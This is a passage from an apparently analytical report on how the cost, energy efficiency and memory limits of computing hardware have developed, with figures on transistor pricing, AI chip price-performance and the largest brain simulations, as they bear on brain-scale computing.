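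Flamm measured processor performance with a standard set of test programs that each run as a single process. On the whole-number tests, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from late 2000 to 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The time for performance to double therefore rose from about a year and a half to more than four years, although transistors were still getting smaller and cheaper.

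Designers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors sharing one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. According to Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work must run in sequence, N cores speed up the program by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). If 5% of the work is sequential, 20 cores make the program only about ten times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times faster.

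Brain simulations suit this kind of hardware fairly well, since a computer can update many neurons at once. But the neurons have to exchange spikes, so the cores spend some time communicating. Graphics processors (GPUs) take parallelism much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units, and now do most of the computing for AI.

Adding cores did not solve the heat problem. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 a chip might have to keep up to half its cores off at any moment to avoid overheating. Makers of AI chips have instead let power use rise. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares Nvidia's B300 with top server and workstation processors that Intel and AMD sold in 2025. The B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and costs almost five times as much. Under Dennard scaling, buyers would have gotten much of its extra performance without a larger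 power supply.

### What happened to prices after 2004

A price index for processors has to account for chips improving each year. Economists do this with a hedonic index. They estimate how a chip's price depends on features such as clock rate, number of cores and memory, and then measure how much the price of a given set of features falls over time.

Flamm's index of Intel's list prices shows that desktop processors became about 70% cheaper a year between 1998 and 2001, about 50% cheaper a year from then until early 2004, and only 3.5% cheaper a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. But *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) found that quality-adjusted processor prices were still falling by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official US index fell by 8%.

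Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret Intel's list prices. Byrne and colleagues argue that Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out, so an index that follows the same models over time misses most of the improvement. Flamm replies that measuring quality mainly by speed leaves out features that affect a chip's cost. In a simulated market where the true price decline was $10, an index that controlled only for speed showed a $75 decline.

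The simulation shows that such a bias can be large, but not how large it was in the real data. Flamm's other evidence makes the slowdown he reports more convincing. A separate index he built from internet retailers' prices fell 40% a year in 2001–2004 but only 16% a year in 2009–2010. He also cites a 2017 study by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels of the wafer prices charged by foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. Adjusted for quality, those prices fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010.

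Flamm found that the prices of memory chips also fell more slowly from late 2011 to 2016, generally at half their earlier rate or less. This slowdown makes large brain simulations harder to afford because they need a great deal of memory.

### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm

The price studies end too early to cover recent nodes, and manufacturers rarely publish their costs. Intel did so twice, but the two sets of figures conflict. In a chart it showed investors in 2012, the cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by about 18% a year after 2007. In the 2015 version, the cost fell by only 12 to 18% a year between the 130 nm and 22 nm nodes, then by 19% a year from 22 nm to 14 nm. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched by then from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores some of the space needed for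 wiring.

Both charts show transistors still getting cheaper at 22 nm, contrary to Zvi Or-Bach's argument in *28 nm* (2014) that 28 nm was the last node of Moore's law, because manufacturers could make transistors smaller after that but not cheaper. Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the claim, since he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits vertically as an alternative to shrinking them. The claim later got support from Google, a large chip customer. Daniel Sims reports in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* that Google's head of chip packaging, Milind Shah, showed a chart at a 2023 engineering conference in which the price of 100 million logic gates (small groups of transistors) had stayed flat since 28 nm. Neither Sims nor Or-Bach, who also wrote about the talk, names the data behind the chart.

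Intel and Google could both be right, because Intel reported what it spent to make its own chips, while a foundry's customer also pays the foundry's profit margin. Intel also makes far more copies of each design. Each chip design needs its own set of photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit on the wafer. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer to a processing cost of perhaps $6,000 to $10,000. Intel sold 300 to 400 million processors a year, so it could spread the cost of its masks over many more wafers.

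The experience of foundries' customers is the better guide to brain-scale computing, since Nvidia and AMD, which design most GPUs, rely on foundries. Both publicly complained about the slowdown in cost reductions, and both kept their graphics chips at 28 nm for five years, skipping the next node. Samsung's head of foundry marketing also said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Intel, by contrast, expected transistors at its 10 nm node to cost 41% less than at 14 nm. But that node arrived two years late, in late 2019, and Flamm calculated that the delay cut the expected saving from 21% a year to under 10%.

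At 3 nm, whether transistors get cheaper depends on the chip's design. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that TSMC's 3 nm process would cut the cost per transistor by about 15% at best, which it called the weakest improvement for a major node in over 50 years. That estimate assumes 56% more transistors per unit of area, which implies that a wafer would cost about a third more. SemiAnalysis expected most designs to gain only about 30% in density, and for them the higher wafer price would cancel the saving.

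The main uncertainty for 2 nm is TSMC's wafer price. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) puts a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more, and concludes that the cost per transistor will rise. PhoneArena, a consumer electronics site, later reported a 2 nm price of only $22,000 to $24,000. The density gain is also small, at about 15% according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Anton Shilov in *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that the usual gain per generation is 20%. The table applies the cost formula to these figures and assumes the same yield at both nodes.

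| Price of a 2 nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor from 3 nm, if density rises 15% | The same, if density rises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | −4% | −8% |
| $24,000 | +4% | 0% |
| $30,000 | +30% | +25% |

Even the most favorable combination gives a saving of 8% for a whole generation, when Intel once saved 32%.

Analysts who sell cost models to the industry and investors are more pessimistic. Ben Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5 nm node and will cost about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm. He is more confident in the direction than in the amounts, which he pieced together from many sources. He adds that costs were almost flat for several nodes before they rose. Dan Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also holds that wafer costs now rise faster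 than density. He says he championed Moore's law for 40 years, which makes his pessimism less predictable than Or-Bach's.

The evidence suggests that foundry customers saved little or nothing per transistor between 28 nm and 3 nm, and that the cost probably rises at 2 nm. But this affects the price of computing less than one might expect. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, which cost about $430 to make at Bajarin's 5 nm figure. Epoch AI puts the chip's price at $34,000 and finds that it does 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. If the H100's transistors had cost twice as much, Nvidia could have covered the difference by charging about 1% more.

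### Later lithography and more expensive research

To print smaller features, chipmakers need better lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its next-generation machines, called High-NA EUV, collect light over a wider angle. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, they can print features as small as 8 nm in a single exposure, compared with 13 nm for current machines. Each High-NA machine costs about $400 million.

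In April 2026, TSMC postponed large-scale use of High-NA EUV machines until around 2029, and Zhang said they were too expensive for profitable mass production, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026). In September, ASML and TSMC gave 2030 as the start of high-volume production. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* reports that Intel is already shipping chips with some layers made on the machines, but TSMC expects to do better without them for now. It is promising up to 15% more speed or 30% less energy use at its A14 node, which will use existing machines. The delay may hold down wafer prices for a few years, but TSMC expects to need High-NA for more and more layers after 2030.

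Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated the number of researchers working on chips by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by researchers' wages. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

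That estimate ends just when progress became harder. Intel had been introducing a new node every two years, but took five years to get from 14 nm to 10 nm. In 2018 the foundry GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, leaving only Samsung, Intel and TSMC working on logic chips below 10 nm. Bajarin estimates that a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. In its review of a December 2025 engineering conference, SemiAnalysis wrote that massive research efforts now yield only small gains.

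Spending on AI currently funds the development of new nodes. High-performance computing, mostly for AI and data centers, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Hutcheson. Bajarin thinks that without AI, the rising cost per transistor would have drastically slowed the development of new nodes. A laboratory with $100,000 to spend therefore benefits from nodes that much larger customers finance. If those customers cut back, T in the affordability formula would probably get longer for everyone.

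### Energy per operation and the Landauer limit

Shrinking transistors also reduced the energy each operation takes. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, around the end of Dennard scaling. At the slower rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade instead of 80-fold.

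Nvidia's B300 draws about 1,100 watts and performs up to about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 5 × 10^-13 joules. At that efficiency, running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain, would take about 500 watts, or 25 times what a brain uses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18 FLOP/s for simulating the brain's spiking neurons, which would take 500 kilowatts, and 10^22 for simulating its electrophysiology, which would take 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Programs that run below peak speed usually need more energy for the same work.

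The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and an operation on the B300 takes about 170 million times as much. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because a single multiplication in today's circuits erases hundreds of bits. Carlsmith estimates that such circuits could perform at most about 10^19 operations per second on the brain's 20 watts, which is 2 × 10^-18 joules per operation. The B300 uses about 250,000 times that, which leaves room for about 18 doublings in energy efficiency.

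Those 18 doublings would take 28 years at Koomey's original pace and 47 years at the later one. They would take longer through better manufacturing alone. If each node cuts energy use by 30%, as TSMC promises for A14, two nodes halve it, so with a new node every two years, 18 doublings would take about 70 years. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) extrapolated the historical trend in energy efficiency, and his scenarios increasingly reached the Landauer limit after 2050. Leakage, heat and the energy used to move data are likely to constrain chips well before they reach that limit.

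In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first human brain emulation used far more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. He chose the trends in price and energy efficiency independently, but cheap chips would probably also be efficient, so his most extreme combinations are less likely than the model implies.

Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. A computer at 3 kelvin could erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back to room temperature.

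Reversible computing might avoid Landauer's limit on energy use, because the limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the information about which one is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation this way. It saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle, such a computer has no minimum energy per operation.

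Reversible circuits could save energy long before ordinary chips reach the limit, because they can recover electrical energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. To do this, they have to move charge slowly. Running at half the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation, but the buyer then needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time, plus extra memory for intermediate results. For a small actor who spends more on chips than on electricity, that would make a brain-scale computer more expensive.

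## How much computing a dollar has bought over time

The computing speed that a dollar buys, M in the affordability formula, has grown several trillion-fold since people did sums by hand. Its doubling time, T, has ranged from about one year to more than twenty, depending on the decade, the kind of chip and what counts as an operation.

### From clerks to personal computers

The longest record is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, from manual arithmetic in 1850 to the computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several: addition times for early calculators, formulas that combine arithmetic speed and memory for the first computers, and standard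 sets of programs for recent ones. Errors can accumulate across linked tests, so a colleague checked the index by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person on that test, close to the 410 billion in Nordhaus's index.

By 2006 a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much calculation as in 1850. Mechanical calculators contributed very little to this gain, since by the early twentieth century they had cut the cost of a calculation only about fivefold. Rapid progress began around 1944 with the first electronic machines. Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which convert to a doubling of computing per dollar every 1.5 years from 1945 to 1955, every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, and every 0.9 years from 1985 to 1995. From 1995 to 2006 it doubled about every 1.1 years. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate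 of the brain's computing power appeared just after the decade of fastest growth on record.

In the early 2000s, small computers gave buyers more computing per dollar than supercomputers did. According to Nordhaus, a standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of progress at the rate typical of the time accounts for a factor of about three, and the rest was a premium for the supercomputer's size.

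Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a trend to a list of computer prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum. After inflation, the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.7 years. Nordhaus's data also gave 5.6 years for a tenfold rise, and Kurzweil's gave 6.7 years. On the Linpack test, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years. This figure is more relevant for brain models, which consist mostly of arithmetic on decimal numbers.

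The rate of improvement also varied widely around the average. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches separately, a tenfold gain took roughly 4.4, 8.7 or 3.5 years, depending on the stretch. The slowest stretch fell in the 1970s and 1980s, and they suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors may explain it. Nordhaus found a slowdown at about the same time but could not explain it. The roadmap's fastest series, which shows supercomputer speed growing tenfold every 3.7 years, does not include prices. Those machines gained speed partly because each new one had more processors, which added to its cost.

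### Ordinary processors slow down

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard test programs and the inflation-adjusted prices of ordinary processors (CPUs). Converted from the base-10 logarithms in the paper to percentages, its results show computing per dollar growing by 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. At that last rate, it would take about 21 years to double. One of the four tests pulls the average down, because computing became more expensive on it after 2015. On the test that benefits most from having many cores, which measures how many whole-number tasks a machine completes in a given time, growth was still about 12% a year.

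Graphics chips did better. Epoch AI collected data on 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that peak 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates from smaller collections ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The 26 chips that AI researchers commonly used improved a little faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the interval is wider, from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better chips over time.

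Coyle and Hampton used the same data but, instead of fitting a single trend line, allowed the rate of improvement to change in 2015. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before then and every 3.7 years afterwards. However, both analyses count only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and in 2016 Nvidia began adding hardware for 16-bit numbers and for multiplying matrices. The measured slowdown is therefore misleading for programs that can use that hardware, though it is real for other programs.

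### AI chips since 2023

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI gave more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the peak speed, in bit-operations, of all the units sold of 24 AI chips and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. In the fitted trend, speed per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, equivalent to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years.

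That growth was very uneven. The table averages Epoch AI's figures for individual chips for each selected quarter. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
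| End of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| End of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Average performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and rose by less than 3% in the last quarter of 2025. A small part of the jump came from declining sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export rules, which offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had dropped out of the sales figures by the end of the year.

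Because the three years of data contain one big step, the growth rate depends heavily on how one calculates it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. The interval of 36% to 66% describes how well a smooth trend fits these twelve quarters. It doesn't predict how often a generation like Blackwell will be released.

An older Epoch AI series grows more slowly. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) uses the release prices of leading data-center chips, plus an eighth of the cost of the eight-chip server that houses each one. Including server costs lowers performance per dollar in every year, but it slows growth only if servers make up a rising share of the total cost. The choice of chips and dates probably matters more. The 30% figure dates from October 2024, before Blackwell affected spending, and a series based on releases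 doesn't weight chips by units sold.

A third estimate falls between the two. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, MIT researchers studied 102 Nvidia data-center chips from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar by 31%, without adjusting for inflation. They criticize Epoch AI's earlier work for analyzing matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units separately, which leaves out the jump in speed when a program moves from one to the other. They use the speed of whichever unit is faster, reasoning that the two compete for the same space on a chip.

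| Series | What a dollar buys | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard tasks | 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Standard tasks | 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions per second | to 2007 | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Test programs on CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Test programs on CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
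| Epoch AI | 32-bit speed of graphics chips | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 32-bit speed of graphics chips | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Rahman | Speed of leading AI chips, with servers | to 2024 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | 16-bit speed of Nvidia data-center chips | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | Bit-operations, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

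### How designers made up for dearer transistors

The cost per transistor for foundries' customers has barely fallen since the 28 nm process. Computing on AI chips kept getting cheaper anyway, mostly because designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor.

The first step was the move to graphics chips. A modern CPU core uses much of its area to run one sequence of instructions as fast as possible. In a graphics chip, groups of arithmetic units carry out the same instruction on different data. This lets more of the chip do arithmetic, provided the program can keep all the units busy.

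Matrix units increased speed further by doing more arithmetic in each clock tick. An ordinary core on an Nvidia chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each tick. The Tensor Core, a matrix unit that Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds a third grid in one tick, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle bigger grids. Matrix units made AI programs much faster because most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, hardware for 16-bit numbers and then matrix units together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

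Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory. They are also less precise, and AI developers have moved to them gradually as new chips added support, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Designers also gave less chip space to precise arithmetic that AI doesn't need. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined, and AMD's top chip of 2025 is about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. A scientist whose model needs 64-bit numbers would have gained little or nothing from the recent progress in Nvidia's chips.

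The chips have grown nearly to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so Nvidia builds in spare cores and switches off the faulty ones. The full H100 design has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit cores, but the products on sale have 16,896 or 14,592. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two chips so that they work as one. This makes the device faster, but the buyer pays for two pieces of silicon, so speed per dollar improves less than speed.

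### One pair of chips, with the bits counted

Nvidia's 2024 claim that its AI chips had become 1,000 times faster in eight years shows how much a reported speedup can depend on the number format. The company compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B200 figure is for data in which at least two of every four numbers are zero, which doubles the chip's speed because it can skip those zeros.

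| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | 2 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1 |
| Everything else | about 130 | 7 |
| Total | about 1,050 | 10 |

Three of the ten doublings therefore came from using simpler arithmetic. The other seven came partly from matrix units, more transistors and the second chip. They are also not adjusted for price, which rose a good deal.

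Epoch AI's bit-operations only partly remove this effect. A chip scores the same if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, but Nvidia's B300 does about three times as many, with 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its score is therefore over 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8 or 16. Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed when it stated that the closely related GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100.

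At 16-bit precision, the B300 is about 120 times as fast as the P100. If it costs 5.5 times as much, as the GB300 does, it performs about 21 times as many operations per dollar, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 37 times. That is growth of 41% a year over nine years instead of 49%, the same rate that the MIT researchers found across Nvidia's whole range.

The same correction affects the quarterly series, since the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. Counting it at its 16-bit speed, with the other chips unchanged, lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2.1. With this correction, a dollar at the end of 2025 bought about 7 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second, and $1 million bought about 7 × 10^16, a fifth less than the headline average implies. This estimate is rough, but it is probably more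 accurate for a program that can't work with 4-bit numbers.

### Whether such gains can happen again

Several of these improvements look like one-time gains. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Nvidia has already added matrix units and removed most of the 64-bit circuits it could give up, so neither change can provide the same gain again. The MIT researchers make this argument against "Huang's law", the claim named after Nvidia's chief executive that AI chips improve far faster than Moore's law predicts. Its latest version implies growth of 138% a year, but the researchers consider it implausible that bit widths can keep falling as they did over the period that figure covers.

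One reply is that the long record consists largely of one-time gains. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes replaced relays in the 1940s, transistors replaced tubes from the 1950s, and microprocessors took over from the 1970s. Each replacement could happen only once, but another followed. The MIT figure of 41% also excludes gains from using fewer than 16 bits, though it includes gains from the earlier move from 32 to 16 bits and from matrix units.

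There are already signs of a new source of gains that measures of peak speed don't capture. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX system, which runs the memory-heavy part of an AI model's work on one set of chips and the calculation-heavy part on another. The chips waste less time, although their peak speeds don't change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity, by the usual measure, grew 2.6-fold.

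History is good evidence that engineers tend to find some way to keep computing progress going, but weaker evidence that they find it on time. Ordinary processors improved very slowly for seven years after 2015, and the trend recovered through a different kind of chip that many existing programs couldn't use. Without new tricks, a reasonable guess is that progress would continue at about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years. Epoch AI reports that growth rate for raw operations per second, before counting matrix units and shorter numbers, and Coyle and Hampton report 21% a year for 32-bit arithmetic per dollar after 2015. Both figures come from Epoch AI's data on overlapping sets of chips, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Even this slower pace depends partly on manufacturing, since Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3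 years* credits growing transistor counts as well as specialized design.

The two main uses of a brain-scale computer may therefore need different values of T. A program that matches human abilities with a neural network can use matrix units and short numbers, so a doubling time of about two years fits it fairly well. A simulation of spiking neurons spends much of its time looking up synapses and adding small amounts to running totals. Unless programmers can recast that work as matrix multiplication, which is difficult when few neurons fire at once, the 3.7-year doubling time for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic may be the better guide. Closing a 1,000-fold shortfall would take about 20 years at the first rate and about 37 at the second.

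### What the units leave out

All the recent series use peak speeds from specification sheets. Nvidia calculates these at the chip's boost clock, which the chip can hold only briefly before it overheats and slows down. If the gap between peak and sustained speed stayed constant, it would affect M but not T. Nobody has shown that the gap is constant, because no benchmark covers all the chips since 2007.

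The prices also exclude some costs. Epoch AI's 2026 figures cover only the chip or the card it sits on, not the rest of the server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which uses Epoch AI's data, excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure. That omission matters more for chips that use over 1,000 watts each than it would have for a personal computer in 1990. Nordhaus included running costs and interest on the purchase price, so his figures aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

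Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips to outsiders in the period covered. That price is fair for Google and Amazon, but a laboratory can't buy the chips at it. Two of these chips, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance at the end of 2025. Without them, average performance per dollar would be about 6% lower.

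Even for Nvidia chips, the price data is partly guesswork. The company usually doesn't announce retail prices for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. The MIT researchers dropped about a third of their chips from the price analysis because they found no reliable price for them. A small actor has little bargaining power and will often pay more than the representative price in these series.

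The most serious omission for brain models is memory. In the 2008 roadmap, the amount of ordinary computer memory that a dollar bought rose tenfold every 4.8 years, faster than processing did. On Nvidia's data-center chips, memory has improved more slowly than processing. Between 2007 and 2025, memory capacity per dollar of chip price grew by only 9% a year, and the speed of access to that memory by about 8%, so they take eight to nine years to double. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because the newer figures divide by the price of the whole chip and Nvidia's fast memory is an expensive kind. Still, buyers who need enough fast memory to hold every synapse have gained far less over the past two decades than the figures for arithmetic imply.

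## What the largest brain simulations needed in machines and memory

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how large or fast a brain simulation can be, because the program does little arithmetic on each piece of data. In the simplest models, a spike needs only one addition for each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. The rest of the work is finding those synapses and moving data, often from one chip to another.

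Memory capacity limits how many synapses a machine can hold. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second, limits how quickly it can process arriving spikes. The interconnect, the set of links between chips, limits how quickly a spike can reach neurons stored elsewhere.

Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, calculates the computing needed for a network the size of a rat's cortex, which his team at IBM simulated. The network had 55 million neurons with about 8,000 synapses each. If every neuron fires once a second and the program updates each neuron every millisecond, then each second the program has to make 55 billion neuron updates and 896 billion synapse updates, and deliver 448 billion spikes. The synapses need so many updates because each one can learn and so changes when either of its neurons fires. IBM's Blue Gene/L had 32,768 processors and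 8 terabytes of memory, which left about 16 bytes for each synapse and 66 bytes for each spike message.

Modha then scaled this up by a factor of 400 to the human cortex, which gave 36.8 petaflop/s, 3.2 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes) and about 2 petabytes per second of communication. The communication figure looks too low, because his own inputs of 22 billion neurons, 8,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and 66 bytes multiply to almost 12 petabytes per second.

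### The memory wall

Processors have improved much faster than the parts that supply them with data. Zanichelli and colleagues report two-year growth rates, which the table extends to ten years.

| | Growth every two years | Growth in ten years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak calculation speed | 3 times | 243 times | 1.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 times | 2.9 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 5 times | 4.1 years |

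After ten years, a processor can do about 23 times as many calculations for each byte it reads from memory, and about 45 times as many for each byte it receives from another chip. Engineers call this widening gap between calculation speed and data transfer speed the memory wall. A program that spends its time waiting for data from other chips becomes only about five times faster over a decade in which peak speed rises 243-fold. These rates describe hardware performance, not performance per dollar, so they can't be used directly in the affordability formula. But they suggest that a doubling time based on peak speed is too short for brain simulations.

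Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 41 teraflop/s (4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s), or about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s. El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes and runs at 1.74 exaflop/s, or about 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s. It is about 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator but has only 540 times as much memory.

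### Two decades of large runs

The table lists the main large simulations in order, with slowdown factors in seconds of computing per simulated second.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.3 million | Spiking neurons, no learning |
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 processors | 9, at one spike per second | Simple spiking neurons, learning synapses |
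| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 | Simulated brain-inspired chips |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | Every synapse modeled individually |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Integrate-and-fire neurons, no learning or signal delays |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 159,000 nodes | 32 | Hundreds of compartments per neuron, no learning |
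| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported | Integrate-and-fire neurons, random fixed synapses |

Size alone is a weak measure of progress, since the oldest run has the most synapses. According to his own account, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, Eugene Izhikevich finished that run in October 2005 on a cluster of 27 processors, each running at 3 GHz, that took 50 days to compute one simulated second. Running it in real time would have taken about 117 million such processors. Gruber (2013), in *large brain simulations*, reproduces a description from Izhikevich's institute of the model as a simplified version of a more detailed one, with the same anatomy but no learning. Storing one byte per synapse would have taken a petabyte, far more than 27 processors of the time could hold, so the program must have recreated the connections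 as it ran.

IBM's later runs were faster but simulated simpler brains. In 2009, IBM and its partners simulated 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion learning synapses, slightly more than a cat's cortex has, according to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reports that the machine had 147,456 processors with a gigabyte of memory each. That is again about 15 bytes per synapse.

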